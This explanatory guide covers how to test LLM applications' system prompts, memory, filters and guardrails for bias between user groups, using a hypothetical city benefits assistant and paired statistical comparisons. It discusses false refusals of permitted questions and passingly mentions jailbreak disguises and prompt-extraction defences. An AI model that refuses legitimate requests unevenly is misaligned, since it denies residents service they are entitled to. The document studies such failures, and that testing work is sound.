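# Testing system prompts and guardrails in language model applications for bias between user groups

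## Which parts of an application can treat users differently, and what counts as bias?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Most people use one through an application, such as a tutor, a helpdesk or a chat window on a bank's website. The organisation that builds the application, called the deployer, usually rents the model from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and adds its own instructions and checks. Researchers who test such applications for bias want to know whether people get different answers because of who they seem to be, going by a name, a dialect or a mention of a disability. If so, the researchers then need to find out which part of the application is responsible, because a deployer can rewrite its own instructions in an afternoon but cannot retrain another company's model.

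Public services now use this design. In May 2026 the British government opened GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from official guidance, to everyone who uses its mobile app. The app had 563,000 registered users that week (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). This section uses an invented example of a similar service, an assistant that advises a city's residents on public benefits. A resident called Amina types, "They cut my hours at the warehouse. Can I get help with the rent?"

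### From the question to the reply

The first text comes from the model's developer, which sets rules for every application built on its model, partly through training and partly through written instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions outrank those of deployers, the firms that build on its models, and deployers' instructions outrank the user's. (OpenAI calls deployers "developers".) Deployers and users can change defaults, such as tone, but not the hard rules. Because the developer's rules are general, they seldom include a fact about Amina, but they can still treat groups differently. For example, OpenAI intentionally applies additional safeguards to users under 18.

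The city's own instructions come next. They might tell the model to use only official guidance and to write plainly. The term "system prompt" covers both the developer's instructions and those of the deployer, here the city. These instructions come before the conversation, take precedence over the user's and are usually hidden from the user. Group information can enter when the software fills in details from the resident's account, such as her name, age or preferred language. It can also enter through a rule that mentions no group. For example, the rule "If it is unclear whether the resident may live in this country, refer them to the office" will send mostly immigrants to the office.

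Hardly anyone can read all of these instructions. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that each party sees only what it wrote itself. The city cannot read the developer's text, the developer may not know what the city is using the model for, and Amina sees neither the city's text nor the developer's. The paper's experiment found that a model's bias shifts when a user's group appears in the system prompt instead of the user's message. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that most providers keep their system prompts confidential, though some now publish part of them. Anthropic is one of these, which allowed the study *Value Leakage* (2026) to test Claude models with the public prompt from Anthropic's chat service. Outsiders have also reconstructed prompts from running systems, according to *From Bias to Positionality* (2026).

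Keeping prompts secret can help protect an application from attack. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) reports that the team published the application's code but withheld the prompts, because its own attempts to trick the system into misbehaving had shown how much the prompts would help an attacker. Users can't rely on asking the assistant for its instructions, because Microsoft suggests that deployers instruct the model to decline such requests. A user may therefore blame the model for something that a line in the prompt caused. Prompts can also change within days. In July 2025, xAI added and removed instructions about political incorrectness in the prompt of its chatbot Grok several times within seven days. A test result therefore applies to the version of the prompt in use on the date of the test.

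If the assistant has a memory, the model may also receive notes from Amina's earlier conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues studied 2,050 such notes from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the notes without any request that the researchers could detect. About 28% contained personal data as European privacy law defines it, and 35% of the participants had notes about their health, although OpenAI's policy is not to store health details unless the user asks. These shares are rough because a language model labelled the notes, and it agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time. Users can open the list and delete entries, so memory is less hidden than the system prompt, but they cannot see how a note affects a given answer. A note that Amina uses a wheelchair is useful when she asks about disability payments and irrelevant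 when she asks about rent, yet the model may receive it both times. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), stored user profiles changed the performance of 11 of 15 models on tests of emotional understanding.

Amina's message is the only layer she sees in full. She could state her group in it, but people seldom do that unprompted. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) describes names in account data and conversation history as more common cues. The word "warehouse" also hints at her income and class. Models pick up such hints and adjust their answers, and users may not know it, as *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes. Earlier messages matter too, since GOV.UK Chat uses them to interpret each new question until the user clears the chat, according to *About GOV.UK Chat*.

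An input filter may stop a message before it reaches the model. A guardrail is any mechanism that refuses, blocks or redirects a request or an answer. One type is a safety filter, a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. The official record of GOV.UK Chat, which the British technology ministry DSIT published in October 2025, describes a simple guardrail that rejects any question containing patterns such as email addresses and card numbers. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* documents a second check, in which a language model returns "pass" or "fail" depending on whether the question looks like an attempt to break the rules.

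A filter can treat Amina differently without any facts about her, based only on the language or subject of her message. Microsoft sells deployers a filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and its *Content filter severity levels* lists eight languages in which the company trained and tested it. Somali is not one of them, and the company warns that accuracy and false alarms may vary in unlisted languages. The same page rates personal accounts of violence as "low" severity, so a city that blocks everything from "low" upwards could turn away a woman who asks for emergency housing because her husband hits her. Her question should pass at the default setting, which starts blocking at "medium". According to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, a blocked request returns an error that names the category, so the deployer can see which category triggered the block, while the resident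 sees whatever message the city has written.

Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two further steps that GOV.UK Chat has at this point, which the city might copy. A router sorts messages into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer, and a search fetches relevant pages by meaning. The search handles varied phrasing well, though the developers say some edge cases remain. In those cases, a resident may get an answer based on the wrong page, but she can notice the mistake because the reply links to the pages it used.

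Then the model writes a reply from everything it has received. The reply also depends on the associations the model learned in training between names, dialects and many other things, and on the refusals its developer trained into it. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, explain why those refusals can depend on the user. People often disguise a forbidden request, for instance with a role-play, so a guardrail has to respond to the whole conversation, including whatever Amina has revealed about herself. This layer is also the hardest to inspect, because the city and its residents see only the answers, and outside researchers can mostly study only what goes into the model and what comes out.

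The output filter comes last. GOV.UK Chat makes another call to a language model, which compares the draft answer with a numbered list of rules on matters such as personal data, illegal advice and political rhetoric, and returns the numbers of any rules the draft breaks. Group information can reach the filter when the draft repeats what the user wrote about her pregnancy or religion. If the filter blocks the draft, Amina doesn't find out that the model had written an answer.

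A user whose request is refused may see only a line such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", which looks much the same whichever layer produced it. Deployers can have almost as much trouble identifying the source. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, 2026), a customer of Microsoft's cloud service complains that the system refuses requests about booking medical appointments, although the filters for violence and self-harm are already at their most lenient settings. A refusal in ordinary prose with no filter error attached suggests, but doesn't prove, that it came from the model itself.

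### Two ways for a filter to be wrong

A filter makes a false positive when it blocks harmless text and a false negative when it lets harmful text through. If the city's rules allow the question that the filter blocked, the resident experiences a false refusal. (A model can produce a false refusal too, with no filter involved.)

Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. Many filters compute a score between 0 and 1 and block text that scores above a threshold. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* explains that at a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, the filter may miss more harmful text, but what it flags is more likely to be harmful. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more ordinary questions.

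An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose 1,000 residents send harmless questions in English and 1,000 send harmless questions in Somali, and the filter blocks 10 of the English messages and 40 of the Somali ones. The overall false positive rate is 2.5%, which may look tolerable, but the rate is 1% for English and 4% for Somali. A higher blocking threshold would lower both rates but might still leave Somali speakers four times as likely to be blocked. A filter with a high false positive rate in a language may also miss real threats in that language, because it handles the language badly.

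### What counts as bias

Bias here means a systematic difference in outcome between groups. This is close to the definition in an international standard for AI terms, which *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) quotes as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". The definition here uses "outcome" instead of "treatment" because a rule can treat everybody the same and still turn one group away more often, as the city's rule on residence does.

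A difference can meet this definition of bias without being unfair. For example, the assistant should mention disability payments more often to disabled residents. The standards bodies' technical report on AI bias, in a passage that the law firm Michalsons quotes, similarly separates "desired bias", which a system needs for its purpose, from unwanted bias. Judging whether a measured difference is unfair requires an argument about the purpose of the service as well as the measurement.

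Outcomes also differ in kind, and Microsoft (2022) sets separate goals for three kinds in the Responsible AI Standard that governs its own products. All three are easy to imagine with the city's assistant.

- **Worse or refused service.** A resident who writes standard English learns which form to use and when it is due. Another, who writes in dialect, gets two vague sentences, or has to rephrase the question three times. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) counts that extra labour as a harm in itself.
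- **Demeaning portrayal.** Two residents ask for a letter to explain late rent. For one the assistant writes about bad luck, for the other about poor money management, and only the names differ.
- **Loss of money or opportunity.** The assistant leaves out a housing supplement when residents of one group ask, and they never claim it.

The lines between these categories are not firm. Microsoft's goal on money and opportunity covers systems that "directly affect" who gets resources, including in social welfare. An adviser that makes no decisions, such as GOV.UK Chat according to DSIT's record, might fall outside it. The *Playbook* has a broader definition, which includes information that a system withholds from some people. *Position is Power* goes further and treats unequal quality of service as part of the unequal distribution of resources. The distinction matters little to someone who is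 short of rent and could lose money because of a vague answer, but it determines what a tester counts. Refusals and missing supplements are fairly easy to count, so Microsoft asks its teams to set in advance the largest gap they will accept in service and in allocation. It asks them to evaluate demeaning output but not to set a similar limit, since people have to judge whether something like a letter is insulting, and they disagree.

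An application can be unfair to its users or to other people. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of how ChatGPT responds to users' names, defines first-person fairness as fairness towards the person in the conversation. Older research mostly concerned third-person fairness, towards people whom a system ranks or judges, such as loan applicants. Amina's rent question raises the first-person kind. If a city official used the same model to rank applications for emergency housing, bias could harm the applicants rather than the official using it. A model could be fair in one sense and unfair in the other, so finding no bias in its rankings would tell the city little about how its assistant answers Amina. When a resident asks for help with a reference for a neighbour, both kinds of fairness matter because the reply affects both people.

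### Why one pair of screenshots proves nothing

A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so the same question asked twice under the same name can get different answers. Both the wording and whether the model refuses can change. Complaints about biased chatbots often rely on two screenshots that show different answers to the same question under two names, but this randomness alone could explain the difference.

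A single pair of replies can be misleading. Suppose the city's assistant mentions the housing supplement in 70% of its replies, whoever asks. If Amina and a neighbour called Emily each ask once, the chance that only one of them hears about the supplement is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. In half of those cases, or 21% of all pairs, Amina is the one who misses out, and screenshots of the two replies would wrongly suggest discrimination.

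A single pair can also hide a real bias. Suppose the assistant mentions the supplement in 70% of replies to people with names like Emily's but in only 50% of replies to people with names like Amina's. Then only Emily is told about the supplement in 35% of pairs (0.7 × 0.5), and only Amina is told in 15% (0.3 × 0.5). In the remaining half of pairs, the two women get the same result, and a tester who ran just one of those pairs would report no bias. The bias is the difference between the two rates, and it takes many replies to estimate either of them.

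## How does a controlled comparison work?

A controlled comparison sends an application the same requests under two identities and compares how often each identity gets a particular outcome. Social scientists were using the method to test employers decades before language models existed. In a well-known American study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. Half had names that sound white, such as Emily Walsh, and half had names that sound Black, such as Lakisha Washington. The résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks (9.65% of them got one, against 6.45% of the others). They assigned the names at random, so the two sets of résumés were equally good on average and only the names could explain the gap.

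The economists also checked that people associated the names with the intended race. They picked possible names from birth records, asked 30 people in Chicago about each one, and dropped names such as Jerome, which is far more common among Black Americans but which many people did not read as Black. They sent four résumés to most advertisements, so they could compare how the same employer treated both groups. About 88% of employers treated the groups alike, mostly by calling nobody. Another 8.4% favoured the white-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the Black-sounding ones. Some employers will prefer one résumé to another for reasons unrelated to the name, so the evidence of discrimination is the gap between those last two figures.

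The method works even better on language models than on employers. An employer would notice two identical résumés under different names, so the economists had to vary them. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of the previous one, so a tester can send it exactly the same words under both names. But in both cases, the test doesn't measure later outcomes. Bertrand and Mullainathan could count callbacks but not job offers, and someone who tests the city's benefits assistant can count how often it mentions a housing supplement but not how many residents end up receiving it.

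### Setting up the test

The tester first chooses an outcome to compare, such as whether the assistant refused or whether it named the supplement. This choice should come before anyone reads the replies, because two sets of replies can differ in length, tone and dozens of other ways, and a tester who checks every one of these will find a few differences that arose by chance.

The tester next chooses the base requests, making sure that the right answer to each doesn't depend on the user's group. For example, "They cut my hours. Can I get help with the rent?" is suitable for comparing an English name with a Somali one. "What support can I get?" is unsuitable for comparing a resident who mentions a wheelchair with one who doesn't, because a good adviser would answer them differently. The requests should also resemble real ones. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and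 Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that a tester would learn little about a free-form chatbot from multiple-choice questions.

The tester then makes two copies of each request and adds a different identity cue to each. The choice of cue can change the result, as a later section explains. Everything else stays the same, including the model version, system prompt, stored memories and settings. Companies sometimes update a model without notice, so sending the copies in random order is safer than running all of one group on Monday and all of the other on Tuesday.

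The same copy can get different replies, so it helps to send each one several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model testing from the AI company Anthropic, considers a simple case where the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. In that case, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from which questions are in the test. After a handful of repeats, adding new questions therefore helps more than repeating the same ones.

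The test should run at the assistant's normal "temperature", the setting that controls how much the model varies its words, because the residents will use it at that setting. A tester could remove most of the randomness by lowering the temperature, but Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can even make the average score less certain.

### Scoring the answers

A program can score simple outcomes by searching for keywords. IMDA notes that such rules are cheap to run and always give the same result for the same reply, but miss paraphrases. Refusals are hard to detect this way because a search for "I can't help" misses a reply that politely changes the subject, and wrongly counts "I can't help you apply online, but here is the form" as a refusal.

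The usual alternative is a second language model, called a judge, which applies written criteria to each reply. A judge can handle paraphrases, but it can have biases of its own. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six models by having them choose the better of two texts with invented labels describing the writers, then swapping the labels. A fair judge would have made the same choice both times. On short stories, Qwen3-235B chose the first story 74 percentage points more often when the labels described its author as educated and the other author as uneducated than when the labels were swapped. Only 13% of its explanations mentioned education, so a tester could not have found the bias by reading them. Gender and ethnicity labels shifted the verdicts by at most 8 points and in no consistent direction. With 100 pairs of texts in each condition, shifts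 that small could be chance. Newer models have replaced all six judges and may have different biases.

A basic precaution is blind scoring, which means removing the name and any other cue to the user's group before the judge or a human scorer sees the reply. The reply itself can still reveal the group. If the assistant answers in Somali, for example, the judge sees the language, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which judges gave higher scores to answers in languages with more training data.

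Style can also mislead a blind judge. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists length and polite tone among the features that can raise a judge's score without improving the answer. If the assistant writes longer replies to one group, a judge biased toward length will score that group's replies higher even when the extra sentences are padding.

People should therefore score a sample of replies themselves and compare the judge's mistakes across groups. Suppose the assistant refuses 10% of requests under each of two cues, but the judge detects 90% of the refusals under the first cue and only 70% under the second. The measured refusal rates will be 9% and 7%, a difference caused entirely by the scoring. Human readers may also notice differences that a yes-or-no score misses. IMDA gives the example of a hiring tool that still recommends a candidate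 when the candidate's gender is changed, but now explains that as a woman she is "naturally suited" to the role.

### A worked example

Suppose the tester writes 400 benefits questions that the city's rules allow. The tester asks each question twice, once with an English name in the account profile (cue A) and once with a Somali name (cue B). The results might look like this.

| | Answered under B | Refused under B | Total |
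|---|---|---|---|
| **Answered under A** | 338 | 30 | 368 |
| **Refused under A** | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| **Total** | 348 | 52 | 400 |

The assistant refused 32 questions (8%) under cue A and 52 (13%) under cue B, a directional difference of 5 percentage points. The two copies had different outcomes in 40 of the 400 pairs, a flip rate of 10%.

If those 40 pairs had split evenly, with 20 refusals only under A and 20 only under B, the flip rate would still be 10% but the directional difference would be zero. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of models that pass sentence in court cases, likewise treats changes between groups as inconsistency, and as bias only if they systematically go in one direction. Some flips would occur even if the name stayed the same, and the next section explains how to measure those.

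To judge whether the lean could be chance, statisticians use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 40 pairs that changed. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper that uses the test to compare a Yiddish language model with a general one, explains that pairs with the same outcome on both sides are uninformative. If the cue had no effect, each changed pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

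(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

If the cue made no difference, a value at least this high would occur in about 2 of every 1,000 such tests, so p is about 0.002.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The estimate's standard error, roughly how far such an estimate tends to be from the truth, is √(40 − 20²/400) / 400, or 1.56 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from about 1.9 to 8.1 points. The true gap might be small, or it might be large enough that Somali names double the refusal rate.

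If the tester had ignored the pairing and treated the replies as two unrelated sets of 400, the gap would still be 5 points, but p would rise to about 0.02 and the interval would widen to between 0.8 and 9.2. Some questions, such as those that mention violence at home, are likely to trigger a refusal under any name. In an unpaired analysis, this variation between questions adds to the uncertainty, because one set might by chance contain more of the questions likely to be refused. Pairing removes that possibility because both names get the same questions. Without it, the tester would need about 770 questions under each name to reach the same precision. Miller calls this reduction in error "free", and it is larger the more the refusals under the two names fall on the same questions.

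McNemar's test applies when each copy has one yes-or-no outcome. If the tester asks each copy five times, each question has a refusal rate under A and another under B, and the analysis uses the difference between the two rates for each of the 400 questions. Counting the repeats as 2,000 separate pairs would be a mistake, because five replies to the same question tend to be similar.

Questions from one template cause the same problem. Suppose the tester made the 400 questions from 40 templates, each with ten versions that differ only in the rent or the number of children. If something in one template leads to a refusal under cue B, it may do so in all ten versions, and the tester has then found one weakness rather than ten. Miller's solution is to treat each template as a cluster and calculate a clustered standard error. With real data from Anthropic's models, clustering tripled the standard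 error on a reading test with many questions about each passage and almost doubled it on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages.

An adjustment of that size could overturn the finding about Somali names. If the differences within a template had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 1.9. The 95% interval would then run from −0.9 to 10.9 points and include zero.

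### How many questions, and how many groups?

The number of questions depends on the smallest gap that the tester wants to be able to find. With one reply per copy, the formula in Miller's guide reduces to

n = 7.85 × (f − d²) / d²

where f is the flip rate and d is the gap. The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a gap of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. At a flip rate of 10%, the tester needs about 310 independent questions to find a gap of 5 points, 1,950 for 2 points and 7,800 for 1 point.

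Many practical tests are much smaller. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These numbers are meant for covering a topic and are too small for most comparisons between groups. At a flip rate of 10%, 50 questions would produce about five changed pairs. Even if all five went against the same group, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

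A small test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence of fairness. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions, and the application refuses four only under A and six only under B. The 2-point gap is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.2 to 8.2 points, so a gap of 8 points remains possible. Another tester asks 4,000 independent questions and finds 195 refusals only under A and 205 only under B. That gap isn't significant either, but the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.2 points. Both testers could truthfully report "no significant difference", but only the second has good evidence that the gap is below 2 points. To claim equivalence, as statisticians call this, a tester sets the largest acceptable gap in advance and checks that the whole interval falls within that limit in both directions.

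Making many comparisons creates the opposite risk of finding differences that do not exist. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%. A common remedy is Holm's method, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails.

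If the tester in the benefits example had used names from five groups, there would be ten pairs of groups, and the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.005. The paired result of 0.002 would pass, but the unpaired result of 0.02 would not. With nine groups there would be 36 pairs, the threshold would fall to 0.0014, and even the paired result would fail.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for such calculations, reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on a test of general knowledge. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the final report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered calculations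 from two conditions to any number. Its conditions are models, but a tester could use identity cues instead to compare several groups at once.

### Parity tests and perturbation tests

The comparison of 400 pairs is an example of what IMDA calls perturbation testing, in which the tester changes one attribute and checks whether the outcome changes. IMDA recommends using indirect cues as well as explicit ones, such as "completed National Service" on a CV, which in Singapore suggests a male citizen. It also recommends testing combinations of attributes, such as gender and caring duties, because a problem may appear only when the two occur together.

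IMDA's other method, parity testing, compares how accurate an application is for different groups. The tester collects realistic cases from each group, establishes the right answer to each case, and compares the rates and types of error. The city might collect 500 typical questions from Somali-speaking residents and 500 from English-speaking ones, and have a benefits officer answer each. It might then find that the assistant wrongly tells 12% of the Somali speakers and 5% of the English speakers that they don't qualify.

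Parity testing can find problems that a change of name would miss. For example, Somali-speaking residents may ask more often about rules for new arrivals, which the assistant handles badly for everyone. They would get worse service overall, even though the assistant would give the same poor answer under an English name. But the city can't tell the cause from a gap in error rates alone, because the groups also ask different questions. Parity testing also requires reliable correct answers and enough cases of each kind in each group, while perturbation testing can be done without correct answers. IMDA wrote this guidance for applications that make decisions or recommendations, so it fits a city assistant that only gives information loosely. The city would still benefit from running both tests.

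Neither test shows which layer of the application is responsible. IMDA suggests finding it by testing a component alone, or by running the whole application with and without that component. If the gap between English and Somali names disappears when the tester switches off the safety filter, the filter probably caused the gap, alone or in combination with another part.

The result of a comparison can depend on which outcome is measured. IMDA's guidelines describe a test of a tool from Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company, that scores job candidates' answers to interview questions. The testing firm Asenion gave the tool fixed answers under invented profiles that differed in gender and race. It then applied the "four-fifths rule" from American employment practice, which treats a group's success rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the reference group's. The benefits assistant would easily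 pass this rule, because it answered 87% of the 400 questions under the Somali names and 92% under the English ones, a ratio of 0.95. But its refusal rate was 1.6 times as high under the Somali names.

Free text needs other measures, such as those used in an audit that the British government published among its examples of AI assurance. A government agency in Singapore hired the testing company Resaro to look for gender and racial bias in a tool that helps teachers write testimonials for students' university and scholarship applications. Before the tool's launch, Resaro generated testimonials for students with varied achievements, activities and personal qualities. It measured how positive and formal each text was, and sorted the adjectives into seven categories of gender stereotype, such as assertiveness and concern for others. It then used a regression to estimate the effect of gender and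 race on each measure, holding the student's other attributes constant.

The audit tested third-person fairness, because the teacher uses the tool and the student bears the consequences. The published account gives no figures for gender or race, so outsiders cannot tell how large a difference the audit could have detected. It reports that the tool invented facts in a small share of testimonials and got some local context wrong, and that the agency dealt with both problems. Resaro acknowledges that teachers' inputs may differ from its own, and that the agency should repeat the audit as the model and the students change.

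### Automatic pair generation

Writing hundreds of good questions by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *A DSL for Testing LLMs for Fairness and Bias* (Morales, Clarisó and Cabot, 2024) describes a program that fills in templates such as "Are {GENDER1} smarter than {GENDER2}?" and compares each reply with an expected answer, in this case "No". The user sets the share of tests that the model must pass and, for questions with numerical answers, the largest acceptable gap between groups. A failure is easy to interpret, but the method works best for closed questions, which few people would ask a benefits assistant.

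*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, December 2025) presents CAFFE, which produces more varied questions. The researchers started with 1,508 pairs of sentences about stereotypes, used a language model to reduce each pair to a topic and two groups, such as "emotional sensitivity, gay men, straight men", and corrected the results by hand. The tester specifies the type of request, such as a question or a recommendation, and a language model writes twelve pairs of prompts for each topic. The researchers chose twelve because further prompts added little new vocabulary. CAFFE then measures how similar the two replies to each pair are, on a scale where 1 means identical, and records a "fairness bug" if the score falls below a threshold.

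With a threshold of 0.9, CAFFE found such bugs in 75% of 10,858 pairs for GPT-4o mini, 89% for a Mistral model and 93% for Llama 2. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers measured similarity. They tried three measures and kept the one that flagged the most pairs. Another, also at 0.9, flagged at most about 6% of pairs for GPT-4o mini. Without an independent judgement of which replies were unfair, a higher count could mean better detection or more false alarms. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that replies can differ and still be appropriate, and leave the final decision to a human tester.

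Some of the prompts also break the rule that the right answer must not depend on the group. One pair asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men, and a thoughtful answer would mention different things for each. Two replies to the same question might also have a similarity score below 0.9, and the reported bug rates don't account for this. The score also can't show which group got the worse reply. Finally, the prompts mostly ask about groups, while a test of first-person fairness needs questions from people who belong to them.

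The city could still use the idea by dividing the work differently. A language model could draft the benefits questions, and a benefits officer could discard any whose correct answer depends on the group. A simple program could then insert the names, so that only the names differ. The tester would count refusals or missing supplements instead of measuring similarity, and would treat all questions from one draft as a cluster.

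## How large must a difference be to count as more than noise?

Changing a patient's gender can change a language model's medical answers, but so can rewording the question. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on 919 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis in which the patient's gender should not matter. Swapping every gendered word, such as "he" for "she", changed 14.9% of the model's answers. Rewording one sentence without changing its meaning or the patient's gender changed 14.1%. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

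A larger model in the same experiment changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording. The 6.0% is a noise baseline, the share of answers that change when the wording changes but the group stays the same. The 1.4-point gap is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.04), so gender probably had some effect on this model. But a tester who reported only the 7.4% would have blamed gender for many changes that rewording also produces.

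### Why "the effect of gender" is hard to define

A tester can change a patient's gender only by changing the text. They might replace the pronouns, write "patient gender: female" or pick a different name. Each edit also changes the grammar, length or word frequency, and the model may respond to any of those changes. Causal inference researchers call such an edit a compound treatment. If different ways of indicating that the patient is female lead to different answers, the effect of gender has a single value only for a specified wording.

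Yang and colleagues take three remedies from the literature on causation. A tester can define the edit so narrowly that all its possible versions have the same effect. A tester can also try many versions and check that the result holds, as in a later section on different identity cues. The third remedy, which Yang and colleagues use, is to settle for an average effect over the versions tried and check that it exceeds what a harmless edit would cause.

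A paraphrase baseline doesn't completely separate the effect of gender from the effect of wording. A paraphrase changes different words from a gender swap, so it shows how the model reacts in general to edits of that size. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, for instance by making a patient sound less reliable. The baseline is then too high, and the test may miss a real effect.

### Three ways to measure the noise

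The paper's main baseline is a paraphrase of the original text that changes the same share of tokens (words or pieces of words) as the gender swap. The researchers have another model, GPT-5.2, write it. In one 58-token post from a health forum, the swap and the paraphrase each changed one token. The paraphrase turned a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

The two rewordings being compared need to be similar in size because larger rewordings change more answers. When the researchers reworded 5% of the tokens in a set of clinical cases, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they reworded 60%, it changed 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a thorough rewrite would therefore make the swap look harmless.

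A simpler baseline is to add the same irrelevant sentence to the start of every case, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." This doesn't require a second model, but the sentence stays the same length regardless of the size of the edit being tested. The simplest baseline is to run the unchanged prompt several times, but this measures only the model's randomness, not its sensitivity to wording.

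### Flips, divergence and direction

The flip rate is easy to calculate, but it does not count changes that leave the outcome the same. Suppose the benefits assistant has a 95% chance of answering a question when the user has an English name and an 85% chance when the user has a Somali one. A tester who records only the most likely outcome for each name sees no flip, because that outcome is an answer in both cases.

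Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities themselves. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. In the example, P is (0.95, 0.05), Q is (0.85, 0.15) and M is (0.90, 0.10). The two sums are 0.0241 and 0.0177, so the divergence is about 0.021. A fall from 55% to 45% is also 10 percentage points and changes which outcome is more likely, but its divergence is only 0.007.

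In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that divergence picked up moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed. However, a tester can calculate divergence this way only if the model's developer reveals the probabilities, which Anthropic does not do for Claude, and the method suits multiple-choice answers better than free text. Divergence also doesn't show which name had the higher chance. It would still be 0.021 if the Somali name had the 95% chance and the English name the 85%.

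A signed regression does measure direction:

change in output = β × d + error

Here d is +1 when the edit goes one way, such as from male to female, and −1 when it goes the other way. With equal numbers of both, β is the average change after reversing the sign of the changes where d is −1. If rewording pushes every answer the same way, that effect cancels out. But real biases can cancel out too. A model might recommend more pain relief to women after surgery but less to women with back pain, and β could be zero. The flip rate or the divergence might still reveal the problem.

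### Similar flip rates, different directions

In the earlier example, a tester asked 400 benefits questions under an English name and again under a Somali name. Suppose the tester also paraphrases the English-name questions without changing the name, and 36 outcomes change, 18 in each direction.

| Change to the English-name question | New refusals | Refusals that disappear | Flip rate | Directional difference |
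|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somali name | 30 | 10 | 10% | 5 points |
| Paraphrase | 18 | 18 | 9% | 0 points |

The flip rates differ by one point. If the two kinds of flip occur independently, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 5 points. A tester who looked only at flip rates might therefore conclude that changing the name had no more effect than paraphrasing.

But compared with the paraphrase, the Somali name added 12 more refusals and removed 8 fewer. These differences nearly offset each other in the flip rate, which rises by only 4 questions in 400, but they add up to 20 questions, or 5 percentage points, in the directional difference. Random changes make the directional difference less certain, but they tend to add and remove refusals equally, so they don't cancel a consistent shift in one direction.

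The tester still needs to check whether the paraphrases raised or lowered the overall refusal rate. If they had caused 28 new refusals and removed 8, the flip rate would again be 9%, but the paraphrases alone would have produced the same 5-point gap. The result would be poor evidence of bias against Somali names.

The same reasoning applies to the 919 medical questions. Because 14.9% and 14.1% are so close, the flip rate is weak evidence of gender bias, but it doesn't rule out that the model gave women the wrong diagnosis more often.

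### Earlier findings against a paraphrase baseline

Yang and colleagues applied their baselines to several published tests, including MedPerturb, a set of clinical cases. Gourabathina and colleagues had used MedPerturb in 2025 and found that changes of gender and writing style influenced language models more than human experts. The reanalysis used 100 cases, with three yes-or-no questions about each: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a doctor, and whether they needed tests or a specialist. The researchers swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or added either uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") or colourful language ("really", exclamation marks).

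The evaluation of two Llama models on five measures included 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

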